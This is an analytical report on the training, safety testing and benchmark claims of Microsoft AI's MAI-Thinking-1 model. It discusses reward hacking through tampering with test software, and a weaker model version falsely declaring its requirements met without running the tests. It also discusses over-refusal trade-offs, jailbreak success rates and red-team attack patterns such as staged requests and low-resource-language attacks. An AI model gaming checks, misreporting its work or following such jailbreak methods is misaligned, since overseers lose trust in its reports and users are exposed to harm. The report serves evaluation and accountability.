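The first two were possible because every original task had already been solved in public. Microsoft AI kept the project's history up to the starting point and deleted the rest. It did not delete the entire history because programmers use it to find out when and why code changed, and the company wanted the model to learn this. SWE-Bench, the benchmark family on which Microsoft AI reports results, had the same weakness until its maintainers fixed it.

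Tampering is harder to stop, because restoring the test files doesn't help if the model has interfered with the software that runs the tests or decides whether two results are equal. Microsoft AI says such methods are "not easily prevented" by hiding or resetting tests. It continues to use language models to monitor for attempts, and to improve its protections as it finds new cases.

Even rare cheating can have a large effect, because this training method gives a success more credit when fewer attempts succeed. Suppose 13 of 128 attempts at a hard task pass, all by the same trick. Each gets an advantage of almost +3, while every honest failure gets about −0.34. Training then makes the trick more common, and it could spread to other tasks where it works. When Microsoft AI retrained the model on its own earlier answers, it could also remove cases of cheating, but only those its monitor or reviewers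 had recognised.

The model might also reproduce a fix from its pre-training text, which included pull requests from public GitHub projects. Blocking the internet and cleaning the history would not prevent this. Microsoft AI says it removed from that text the coding problems used in later reasoning training, but it doesn't make clear whether these included the pull requests behind the software tasks.

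Microsoft AI deserves credit for describing these failures, but it doesn't report how often the model cheated, how much the countermeasures helped, or how often the monitor missed something.

### Practice with simulated services

The other part of the specialist's training covered everyday business applications, such as those for managing stock, scheduling, writing reports and helping customers. Microsoft AI built simulated versions of these applications, each with its own database and tools. These environments often have more than 50 tools, compared with two in a software task, so choosing the right one is a large part of the work.

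People prepared some of the environments, and language models generated more than 150 others, with 130,000 tasks in total. The models started from a plain-English description, such as one of a travel booking service, then wrote the tools and filled the database. To create each task, they chose a likely sequence of tool calls, added the records it needed, such as customers or flights, and then wrote a request that the sequence would satisfy. The system ran each sequence to confirm that the task worked, and removed tasks that were too similar to others.

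In another invented example, a customer asks to move a flight from Thursday to Friday and keep an aisle seat. The model has to find the booking, look for Friday flights, check the seats and make the change. A grader can then check that the database has one Friday booking with an aisle seat and none on Thursday. The order of the searches need not matter if the final booking is right.

Graders also assessed the model's final answer and its tool use. For the generated tasks, an AI judge split each request into parts and scored them separately, so the model could get some credit for moving the flight even if it forgot the seat. Other graders, used across all the environments, rewarded the model for giving tools valid inputs, avoiding repeated calls, and making several calls at once where possible. Microsoft AI also included requests that needed no tools, because the model could otherwise learn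 to call one every time.

There were about 870 generated tasks per environment, but fewer than three software tasks per repository. Microsoft AI varied the requests by inventing different kinds of user for each environment, but the model still saw the same simulated services many times. The training system also protected tasks from temporary faults and rate limits. This made the scores more reliable but probably gave the model less practice with problems common in real services.

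Microsoft AI describes searching for reward hacking only in the software tasks. It reports no cases in the simulated services, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since a model can also learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes.

### What carried over, and what the model did not practise

Microsoft AI published excerpts from weaker and stronger versions of the model at work. In one Python project, the weaker version listed its changes and declared every requirement met without running the tests. The stronger version ran the tests and then rechecked the requirements. The reward encourages running the existing tests because many of them also count towards the final grade.

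In a Java project, a code generator wrongly included private classes in its output. The weaker version of the model searched neighbouring code largely by trial and error, while the stronger version looked for the component that supplied the list of classes.

Another comparison is less convincing. A weaker version working on Leaflet, a map library, spent several steps checking whether a file used tabs or spaces. Some of this checking was necessary because the editor rejects text that doesn't match exactly, but Microsoft AI presents it as a fixation on the mechanics of editing. The stronger version read the code and tests at length before changing anything, but it was working on a different project.

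Better evidence that training on software tasks can work comes from outside Microsoft. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that its method raised a 72-billion-parameter open model from 11% to 39% on SWE-Bench Verified. The trained model also solved 35% and 31% of the tasks in two collections from SWE-rebench. Microsoft AI also shows its model's score on SWE-Bench Verified rising during training, but it can't attribute the whole rise to software tasks because it mixed in science, mathematics and competitive programming problems.

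Microsoft AI found that including science problems made training more stable and improved the model's software work and tool use. Software and tool-use tasks neither helped nor harmed its performance on science problems. This may be because science problems give the model extended practice in the careful reasoning needed to find bugs, while an agent's individual steps are often short and give it less practice in long arguments. Microsoft AI did not test this explanation or publish figures for the size of the effect.

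The model also had no training environments designed specifically for work in a terminal, the text window where people type commands to a computer. It used a command line in every software task, but mainly to repair a project. Microsoft AI tested the finished model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which also includes system administration, security and data science. The model scored well below most of the rivals Microsoft AI listed, and the company says the score reflects skills carried over from the model's broader training.

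## Training and testing for helpfulness and safety

Microsoft AI trained its third specialist model, for helpfulness and safety, on requests where a program can't check the response the way it can check whether code passes its tests. A program can't judge, for example, whether advice to a grieving friend is tactful or whether a refusal was justified. The team kept its reinforcement learning recipe but took the rewards from human ratings, AI judges and simple rules. These can conflict, so the team also had to decide which should take priority.

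### Rewarding what no program can check

The reward model is a language model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Microsoft AI trained it from a version of MAI-Base-1, using ratings from annotators at several suppliers who scored multiple answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5. The model learned to predict these scores from the prompt and all the answers.

Scores are easier to compare when the reward model reads the answers together, but those after the first are less reliable because the model's earlier predictions influence its later ones. Microsoft AI therefore runs the reward model once per answer, with a different answer first each time, and keeps only the first score. For answers A, B and C, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. The reward is the probability of the top score, 5. If A has a 35% chance of a 5 and B has a 20% chance, their rewards are 0.35 and 0.20, even if the most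 likely score for both is 4. The team found that this made training steadier than the alternatives it tried.

Changing which answers the reward model scores highly requires collecting new ratings and retraining it. AI judges are quicker to adjust, because engineers only have to rewrite their instructions. However, judges that mark against a detailed rubric tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. To counter this, Microsoft AI works out a range of acceptable lengths for each prompt in advance and penalizes answers outside it. Answers that are too short are also penalized because otherwise the model could score well with curt ones.

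The judges score style against a guide: few emojis, little preamble, no flattery and a professional tone unless the user wants something else. They give 0 for major problems, 1 for minor ones and 2 for none. This coarse scale worked better than finer ones or rubrics written for each prompt. Microsoft AI says this is because it leaves the judge more room for interpretation, which makes the judge harder to exploit.

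Simple rules check requests such as "use fewer than 10 words". They are less open to reward hacking than the other two sources, and the model can train on the same examples more often without harm. When a program can't check an instruction, an AI judge gives a yes or no for each requirement, and the system averages several verdicts. The training prompts cover more than 40 subject areas. Some prompts contain conflicting instructions from the platform's owner, the developer and the user, to teach the model whose to follow.

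### When the rewards disagree

Microsoft AI ranks the rewards in one of two ways, depending on the prompt, because adding them together would let the one with the largest numbers dominate.

For instruction following, a lower-priority reward counts only if every answer in the group has the same score on the higher-priority one. Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 50 words and the model writes four answers. (The numbers are invented, and real groups are larger.) If C is too long, only the word limit counts. If all four keep to the limit, quality decides:

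| Answer | Quality | Advantage if C is too long | Advantage if all four keep to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.58 | −1.40 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.58 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.9 | −1.73 | +1.40 |
| D | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.20 |

When C is too long, training makes C less likely even though it is the best written, and rewards the poor answer A as much as B. This keeps the model from learning to break instructions in order to write better answers. But exact ties must be uncommon in large groups, especially since Microsoft AI keeps only prompts that are challenging for the model, so quality may have had little influence on training with these prompts.

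Safety acts as a gate on the reward, so an answer that breaks Microsoft's policies gets the minimum, whatever its quality. Suppose the reward were instead a weighted average, with 30% for safety and 70% for quality. A fluent but unsafe answer, with 0 for safety and 0.9 for quality, would get 0.63. A clumsy refusal, with 1 for safety and 0.2 for quality, would get only 0.44, so training would favour the unsafe answer. With the gate, the refusal still gets 0.44, but the unsafe answer gets the minimum.

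In an audit of answers from training, the reward model gave 3 or more out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke policy, probably because annotators reward clear, complete writing and a harmful answer can be both clear and complete. Microsoft AI doesn't say how many answers it audited or what share of acceptable ones scored 3 or more. If that share was also near 88%, the scores barely distinguished acceptable answers from those that broke policy. In the same audit, safety ratings on a numerical scale had a correlation of only 0.29 with the yes-or-no verdicts on policy, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

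The gate makes the safety judge's verdict decisive. A well-written harmful answer can earn a high reward if the judge misses the violation, and a good answer gets the minimum if the judge wrongly flags it. Microsoft AI publishes no error rate for this judge. The gate also fails to help on the prompts where the model is least safe, because the model learns nothing from a group of unsafe answers that all get the same reward.

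### Too much refusal and too little

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything, so a safety score means little without a measure of unnecessary refusals. Microsoft AI argues that a model that refuses legitimate requests in the name of safety fails to serve people. Its announcement called MAI-Thinking-1 a step towards "Humanist Superintelligence", its name for advanced AI that serves people and organizations without replacing them. The company wants its models to remain under human control and to support people's autonomy.

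The training prompts include harmful requests and borderline ones. Microsoft AI collected the harmful requests from people and from automated attacks. The model should refuse these fully, or refuse in part and offer a safe alternative. Borderline requests touch on a sensitive subject but deserve an answer. For instance, a student who asks why countries banned chemical weapons should get a proper explanation.

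Judges score each response on policy compliance, how far it engages with the request, and style. The engagement score penalizes both needless refusals and answers to severe requests. The style score covers things like acknowledging a user's distress without moralizing.

The same reward penalizes unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal, as the launch announcement said, but it penalizes unsafe compliance more heavily. An unsafe answer fails the gate and loses the entire reward, while a needless refusal lowers only one part of a weighted score. That is sensible where the possible harm is serious. However, the reward still favors refusal when the judge's verdict is hard to predict, so the borderline prompts have to counteract that incentive.

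### Scoring honesty

For honesty, Microsoft AI wanted the model to give right answers when it could and to express doubt when it couldn't. It used well-documented questions, obscure ones and questions with a false premise, such as one about the year in which a person won a prize they never received. The team prepared reference answers in advance with the help of search. An AI judge then puts each response into one of five categories. Microsoft AI doesn't publish the reward for each, so the values in the last column are invented:

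| Response | Microsoft AI's reward | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | Highest | +1 |
| Unconfident and correct | Reduced | +0.5 |
| Not attempted | Neutral | 0 |
| Unconfident and incorrect | Not specified | −0.5 |
| Confident and incorrect | Steepest penalty | −2 |

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right. A confident answer scores 0.7 on average and a hedged one 0.4, so the model should answer confidently. At 60%, a confident answer scores −0.2 on average and a hedged one 0.1, so it should hedge. At 30%, both average below zero, so it should say that it doesn't know. With these values, a confident answer is best above 75%, a hedged one between 50% and 75%, and saying "I don't know" below 50%. A harsher penalty for confident mistakes would raise the 75% threshold and make the model more cautious.

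This is a good design for factual questions, since a model with no reward for answering "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong guess would always guess. But it covers only part of what people usually mean by honesty. An assistant can answer factual questions accurately and still report that it has finished a job when it hasn't, as a weaker version of the model did in one Python project. The honesty data Microsoft AI describes consists of questions about the world and doesn't cover the model's reports on its own work.

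### The comparison with Sonnet 4.6

Microsoft AI tested the balance between safety and refusal with prompts from public safety tests, Copilot logs and outside suppliers. AI judges classify each request by subject, sensitivity, apparent intent and purpose. If a user has disguised a harmful request, the judges first identify the underlying request, so that the model can't do well just by recognizing a familiar disguise. Another judge then specifies what a suitable response would do. For harmless requests, a fixed standard penalizes hedging and refusal.

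Each model gets two scores per category of harm. For the safety score, a judge rates the model's responses to highly sensitive requests, and the score is the share rated above 3 out of 5. The helpfulness score is the share of low-risk requests the model answers without needless refusal or hedging.

Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 balanced safety and helpfulness better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories. Its largest gains were in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in self-harm, and in elections and politics. The remaining categories were hate, cyber harm, illegal content, sexual content and regulated goods. Microsoft AI says it counted a category if the model did better on safety, helpfulness or both, so the model could have done worse on one of the two in some of the five.

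Microsoft AI gave more weight to prompts that the model passed only some of the time, because these reveal improvement best. As a result, the scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The company also used this test set to decide which versions to release, which favours its own model, as in the base-model comparison. A narrow win in five of eight categories is weak evidence that MAI-Thinking-1 is the safer model, though it does suggest that the two are in the same range.

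To be released, a candidate version had to reach a threshold on every safety test in a fixed set and do no worse than the last accepted version. The team set the threshold by comparing its recent training recipes and finding the point beyond which more safety would cause too many refusals or reduce quality too much, so the standard depends on what the team can currently achieve rather than on a fixed level of acceptable risk. If every recipe in a cycle were poor at resisting some attack, the threshold would be low as well. The rule against getting worse keeps the standard from slipping, but it doesn't guarantee that the standard was high enough to begin with.

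### Resistance to deliberate attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse. Microsoft AI started with 2,500 harmful scenarios from suppliers, its own testers and public benchmarks, and turned them into about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. It grouped these by how much the attacker changes the original request. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

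| Model | Single simple change | Several changes combined | Attacks that adapt or span several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4% | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 17.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 came second against simple attacks, last against combined ones and third against adaptive ones. Microsoft AI reasonably calls the model's rates comparable with those of the two Claude models. It doesn't state how many prompts were in each group. If the prompts were split evenly, chance alone could produce differences of about two percentage points in the two harder groups. MAI-Thinking-1 trailed GPT-5.4 by more than that on combined attacks and led it by more than that on adaptive ones.

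The rivals' results include the effect of any safety filters that their providers run around the models, while Microsoft AI mentions no such filter for its own. The test may therefore understate how well MAI-Thinking-1 would do in a finished product, where Microsoft AI adds safety classifiers, according to its *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*. However, Microsoft AI trained the model on prompts from the same families of automated attack that it used in the test, so an attacker with a new method might succeed more often than these attacks did.

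None of the four models is secure in absolute terms. More than a quarter of the adaptive attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 succeeded, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

#### Red-teaming

Fixed tests can only contain known attacks, so Microsoft AI also used red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. In 15 rounds during development, safety researchers and outside annotators tested the model on more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories. In each scenario, the tester had a goal and pursued it over five to ten conversation turns, because a model that refuses at first may comply later.

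The same six attack patterns accounted for most of the successful attacks. Broadly, they placed a harmful request in an innocent or authoritative setting, or approached it in small steps. Microsoft AI treats these patterns, rather than individual prompts, as the lasting weakness because anyone can reword a prompt. It now uses the patterns as a checklist when it collects new training data.

The success rate of attacks in the highest-priority categories fell by about 22% between the versions before these fixes and the final candidate. The reductions were about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. These reductions are relative, and Microsoft AI doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining risk is unclear. A 22% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%. The overall figure is close to the smallest of the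 four, so either attacks on mental health made up much of the total, or categories that Microsoft AI doesn't list improved less.

Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside suppliers ran further tests, which Microsoft AI calls independent. The Red Team is separate from the model's developers but is part of Microsoft. The testers found that automated attacks that refine themselves against the model were too effective. Microsoft AI responded by generating such attacks itself and training the model on those that succeeded. It reports that this greatly reduced the attacks' success but gives no figures.

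In six Asian and African languages, they also obtained content that the model reliably refused to give in English. Little of the pre-training text was in other languages, which makes this less surprising. Translating effective English attacks into those languages and training on them closed much of the gap, but Microsoft AI says languages with little available text still need work.

### What the safety testing left out

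The internal red-teaming was mainly in English. Testers occasionally used other languages to try to get round the model's defences, but they did not systematically test the model in those languages. They did not test its use of tools.

The omission of tools matters because the model's training included hundreds of thousands of tasks in which it ran commands and called services. Besides giving harmful advice, an assistant with tools can delete files, send out private data or come across hostile instructions in a web page or document. In the model's later entry in the Foundry catalogue, Microsoft AI states that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or controls in the surrounding software. It holds developers responsible for the security of the tools they connect. Using the model in languages that the entry doesn't list is also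 out of scope, as is relying on it alone for decisions about matters such as medical care, jobs or credit.

Structured tests of dangerous capabilities were also out of scope for the release. These tests measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, whereas refusal tests measure only whether it declines to help. MAI-Thinking-1 did well on refusals about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a quarter of the adaptive attacks got past its refusals in general. The risk therefore depends heavily on what the model can provide when its refusals fail, and Microsoft AI has published no measurement of that.

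Microsoft's policy for such risks is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Under it, the company tracks certain capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and models how each could cause harm to guide its red-teaming and evaluations. The framework dates from February, four months before the launch, so it contains no results for this model. Microsoft may have assessed MAI-Thinking-1 under the framework without publishing the outcome, but the technical report's account of safety testing mentions no such assessment.

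The June model card adds no information. Its section on safety techniques has two sentences. One repeats the definition of Humanist Superintelligence, and the other refers readers to the technical report. Microsoft AI, which is the model's provider, wrote under "Acceptable use policy" that the provider had not supplied this information.

### The draft code of conduct

On 14 September, Microsoft AI opened a six-week public consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its MAI models (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The draft runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, summed up its core philosophy as the principle that people matter more than AI.

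Some of the rules resemble existing safety policies. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, listed bans on helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on producing violent or sexually explicit content, and on offensive cyber operations. The rules on human control go further. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, gave a detailed account of them:

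- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors.
- Work that a model does on its own must have an agreed stopping point. An agent with permission to process invoices until six o'clock could not carry on afterwards without new permission.
- Web pages, files, the output of tools and messages from other AI systems have no authority over the model by default.
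- The code ranks above the policies of the business that deploys the model, which rank above the user's preferences.
- A model must fail at a task if succeeding would seriously violate the code.

The last rule applies the logic of the safety gate to whole tasks rather than single answers. It would also forbid some behavior Microsoft AI saw in training, if tampering with tests to pass a software task counts as a violation. The published safety tests provide little evidence about whether the model follows these rules, because they measured its responses to harmful requests, not whether it stops on command or keeps an honest record of what it did.

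Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, noted that the draft appeared as Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower development. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for AI companies to coordinate, which meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact, and he pointed to unsolved problems such as finding a neutral third party. Yet his own division left structured tests of dangerous capabilities out of scope for this release.

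Hennis, who writes for the AI training firm Future Prep, was more critical. He praised the draft for being specific, but stressed that it covers only MAI models and not others that Microsoft uses or hosts. The parts of Copilot that run on OpenAI's models would therefore fall outside it. The draft also leaves legal and contractual duties unchanged, and describes itself as a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how models behave now. Hennis advised buyers to treat it as evidence of what Microsoft intends, not as a safeguard.

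Anthropic already uses a comparable document, its constitution, to train its Claude models. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026) reported that in June Suleyman called it "really, really dangerous" for the document to include speculation that Claude might be conscious. His objection fits Microsoft AI's view that models must remain subordinate to people. When the consultation opened, Microsoft's document, unlike Anthropic's, had not shaped models that people use.

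MAI-Thinking-1 belongs to the family of models that the draft describes, but Microsoft did not use the draft to train it. Woollacott reported that Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it for models developed from 2027. Customers can still use the draft to test MAI-Thinking-1, for example by telling it to stop at a certain point and checking whether it does.

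## Reading the benchmark and human-preference results

Microsoft AI claimed at launch that MAI-Thinking-1 was "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark and that raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In August the company also claimed that the model was state of the art for its size. The published figures support the coding claim and show a slight preference for MAI-Thinking-1 over Sonnet, but the August claim conflicts with Microsoft AI's own results table.

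### Eight tests of reasoning and coding

The main results come from eight public tests. The last column shows how much a score changes when the model solves one more task:

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | One task is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, AIME 2026 | Solve problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils | 30 each | 3.3 points |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Solve problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, also for school pupils | Not stated | |
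| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions at graduate or research level | 198 | 0.5 points |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Write a program that solves a competition problem, in one go | 1,055 | 0.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete a job at a command line, in areas such as security, data science or system administration | 89 | 1.1 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix a reported problem in a popular Python project | 500 | 0.2 points |
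| SWE-Bench Pro | Make harder changes to real projects, often in several files and not only in Python | 731 | 0.1 points |

Programs do nearly all the marking. They compare answers, run the model's code against tests, or check the state in which the model left the machine. Each score is the average percentage of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Microsoft AI ran its own model and copied the other scores from the rivals' model cards and release announcements. A dash means that it found no official score:

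| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 52.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 95.6 | — | — | 89.9 | — | 59.1 | 79.6 | — |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.8 | — | — | 91.3 | — | 65.4 | 80.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | — | — | — | 92.8 | — | 75.1 | — | 57.7 |
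| Kimi K2.6 | — | 96.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.1 | — | — | 82.4 | 83.3 | 46.4 | 73.1 | — |
| DeepSeek V4 | — | — | 95.2 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 67.9 | 80.6 | 55.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | — | 95.3 | 82.6 | 86.2 | — | 69.0 | — | 58.4 |

MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't lead on any of the eight tests. It has the higher score in six of the table's 35 comparisons with a rival model. Four of those are against DeepSeek V3.2, and the other two are against Sonnet 4.6 on AIME 2025 and against GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on HMMT. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, MAI-Thinking-1 has the lowest score listed.

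Microsoft AI acknowledges this in its technical report, writing that the model "does not lead the field" but performs consistently well. On the launch page, however, it published the table as an image with a text description for people who can't see it. According to that description, MAI-Thinking-1 "leads with the highest scores across most benchmarks", which is the opposite of what the table shows. Software may well have generated the sentence, but anyone who relied on it was misinformed.

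Moonshot's product website, Kimi, lists several of the scores shown as dashes in Microsoft's comparison. Opus 4.6 got 96.7 on AIME 2026, 96.2 on HMMT and 88.8 on LiveCodeBench, and GPT-5.4 got 99.2 on AIME 2026 and 97.7 on HMMT. All five scores are higher than MAI-Thinking-1's. Moonshot also includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Microsoft AI left out. Gemini beat MAI-Thinking-1 on all seven tests for which both have a score, though by only 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

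### "Toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6

The coding claim is based on SWE-Bench Pro, where MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8 and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4. The 0.6-point gap is about four tasks out of 731.

Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. If the benchmark's makers had picked a different 731 tasks of the same kind, the score would have come out slightly higher or lower. The standard error measures how large such a shift typically is:

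√(0.528 × 0.472 / 731) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

Two models that attempt the same tasks can be compared somewhat more precisely than this, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. Calculating the gain in precision requires each model's result on every task, which Microsoft AI doesn't publish. Still, a 0.6-point difference is well within the noise, and "toe-to-toe" is a fair description.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 flatters MAI-Thinking-1, because Opus 4.6 had the lowest score of the five rivals with a score on this test. GPT-5.4 was 4.9 points ahead and Kimi K2.6 was 5.8 points ahead. Those gaps are harder to attribute to chance, so Microsoft AI could not have made the same claim about either model.

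Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.6 by then, releasing Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, almost seven weeks before Build, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 11.5 points lower, a difference of about 84 tasks. Microsoft AI named the version it compared, so its claim was accurate, but a reader who took "Opus" to mean Anthropic's current model would have been misled.

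On SWE-Bench Verified, the older and easier test, Opus 4.6 was 7.3 points ahead of MAI-Thinking-1, and even the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 was 6.1 points ahead. The launch post highlighted the coding test on which MAI-Thinking-1 came closest to Anthropic's models.

### The "weight class" claim

In June, Microsoft AI placed the model "among the strongest models in its weight class". On 12 August, it updated the page to claim "SOTA performance on maths, knowledge and coding for its weight class". This is a stronger claim, because SOTA ("state of the art") normally means the best result anyone has achieved.

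The company doesn't define the class, but any definition based on size would have to include Kimi K2.6. The model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi K2.6*, lists 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, compared with 962 billion and 35 billion for Microsoft's model. SemiAnalysis and NVIDIA give the same size for Kimi K2.6. They may have copied it from Moonshot, but the weights are public, so anyone with enough storage can count them.

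Kimi K2.6 scored higher on all seven tests for which both models have a result. The tests cover mathematics, scientific knowledge and coding, the areas named in the August claim. The smallest gaps are 1.9 points, on AIME 2026 and LiveCodeBench, and the largest is 20.7 points, on Terminal-Bench. The AIME gap is only about half a problem and means little by itself. But if the two models were equally good and the tests independent of one another, Kimi would come out ahead on all seven only once in 128 times. (The tests do overlap in what they measure, so the true odds are less extreme.)

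Microsoft AI let MAI-Thinking-1 write up to 256,000 tokens per answer on the mathematics, science and programming-competition tests, more than two and a half times the 98,304-token limit Moonshot reports for Kimi on reasoning tests. Most of MAI-Thinking-1's scores changed little when Microsoft AI halved its limit to 128,000. Its score fell from 94.5 to 93.6 on AIME 2026, from 84.9 to 84.3 on HMMT and from 87.7 to 87.3 on LiveCodeBench.

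Even Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, was a close match for MAI-Thinking-1. By Moonshot's figures, K2.5 beat MAI-Thinking-1 on five of the same seven tests. MAI-Thinking-1 was ahead on LiveCodeBench, by 87.7 to 85.0, and on SWE-Bench Pro, by 52.8 to 50.7. According to SemiAnalysis, K2.5 has the same architecture and size as K2.6.

The August page has the same AIME scores as in June, 97.0 and 94.5, and no new results to show whether Microsoft AI had since improved the model enough to justify the stronger wording. Microsoft's own table included Kimi K2.6 from the start, so the company had the figures that contradict the claim.

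The June wording is better supported. DeepSeek V3.2 also has a similar number of active parameters, and MAI-Thinking-1 beat it on four of the five tests they share and trailed it by 0.4 points on the fifth. "Among the strongest" is a reasonable description of a model that competes with K2.5 and usually beats V3.2, especially one that Microsoft AI trained without a teacher model from another company.

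### Scores from different set-ups

A benchmark fixes the tasks, but whoever runs it chooses many of the settings. For a coding test, the tester chooses which tools the model gets, how much it may write, how many steps it may take and how many times to repeat the test. Most developers choose settings that suit their own model.

GPT-5.4's results on Terminal-Bench show how much this can matter. Microsoft's table lists it at 75.1, but Moonshot got 65.4 when it ran GPT-5.4 under the same conditions as its own model, as reported on Kimi. The 9.7-point difference is about nine of the 89 tasks. Neither figure is neutral, because OpenAI had an incentive to get the best score from GPT-5.4 and Moonshot didn't. MAI-Thinking-1 scores far below both figures.

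Microsoft AI ran its coding tests with the same simple loop it used in training and, on the two SWE-Bench tests, the same two tools. The model could take up to 1,000 steps and use 256,000 tokens of context. Moonshot gave Kimi K2.6 six tools, including separate tools for viewing and creating files, and averaged ten runs. MAI-Thinking-1 might have solved more tasks with a more elaborate set-up.

MAI-Thinking-1 came last in the Terminal-Bench comparison, even though Microsoft AI ignored the benchmark's time limits, which can only have helped. Microsoft AI says it dropped the limits so that slow servers would not affect the result. That is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but it gives the model a small unfair advantage over models that other companies tested under the limits. Microsoft AI also gave the model only a command line, which may have held it back.

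#### Checking the AIME scores

Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so the two scores are less precise than they look. The lead over Sonnet 4.6 on AIME 2025, which Microsoft AI highlights, is 1.4 points, or less than half a problem. Repeating the exam many times reduces the effect of luck in the model's attempts, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics. By the same formula as before, the standard error for a score of 97% on 30 problems is about 3 points.

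AIME 2025 has also become too easy to separate the best models. MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97.0%, missing slightly less than one problem per exam, and Opus 4.6 scores 99.8%, missing almost none. HMMT is more informative because scores in the table range from 82.6 to 95.2, with MAI-Thinking-1 near the bottom.

Microsoft AI also doesn't fully explain how it scored AIME. It says its scores are averages of four runs unless it states otherwise, but four runs can't produce the reported AIME scores of 97.0% and 94.5%. Four runs of a 30-problem exam give 120 answers, so 116 right answers would score 96.7% and 117 would score 97.5%. No whole number of right answers gives 94.5% either. Microsoft AI most likely used more runs. This is no reason to doubt the results, since more runs would make them steadier, but anyone trying to reproduce them would need to know how many runs were used.

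### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Most of the tests are older than some of the training data. Students took AIME 2025 in February of that year, and Microsoft AI collected web pages until September. The problems in LiveCodeBench v6 date from May 2023 to April 2025, before Microsoft AI stopped collecting code. GPQA has been public since 2023. The training data could therefore include questions and answers from all three tests.

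AIME 2026 and HMMT took place in February 2026. The only pre-training text more recent than that comes from books and journals, which are unlikely to contain the contest problems so soon. However, Microsoft AI gives no cut-off date for the problems it used in reinforcement learning, some of which came from competition archives.

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 2.5 points lower on AIME 2026 than on AIME 2025. Such a drop can suggest that the older questions were in a model's training data, but 2.5 points is only three-quarters of a problem. Opus 4.6 dropped slightly more, from 99.8 to the 96.7 that Kimi lists, so the 2026 exam may just have been harder.

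Microsoft AI kept Hugging Face and known test questions out of the pre-training text. It also checked its reinforcement learning problems against the science, mathematics and programming benchmarks in three stages, looking first for identical questions, then for those that shared many short strings of characters, and finally for those with a similar meaning. The last stage matters because a forum post might reword a contest problem or rename its characters. Microsoft AI says it tuned the process to exclude any leak while keeping as much data as possible. It doesn't report how many problems the process removed, or how often manual checks found one it had missed.

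Microsoft AI is less explicit about removing SWE-Bench Pro, the test behind the headline coding claim, from its pre-training text. It says it removed benchmark pull requests but names only SWE-Bench Verified, although SWE-Bench Pro also consists of changes to public projects. Its more general statement that it removed coding problems used in evaluations may cover SWE-Bench Pro.

A model that had memorised answers to SWE-Bench Verified should do much worse on SWE-Bench Pro. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 20.7 points lower on Pro, a smaller drop than for Kimi K2.6 (21.6 points), DeepSeek V4 (25.2) or Opus 4.6 (27.4). So there is no sign here that leaked answers gave Microsoft's model an unusual advantage on Verified. But a leak of SWE-Bench Pro could also explain the smaller drop, so these figures can't show that both tests are free of leaks.

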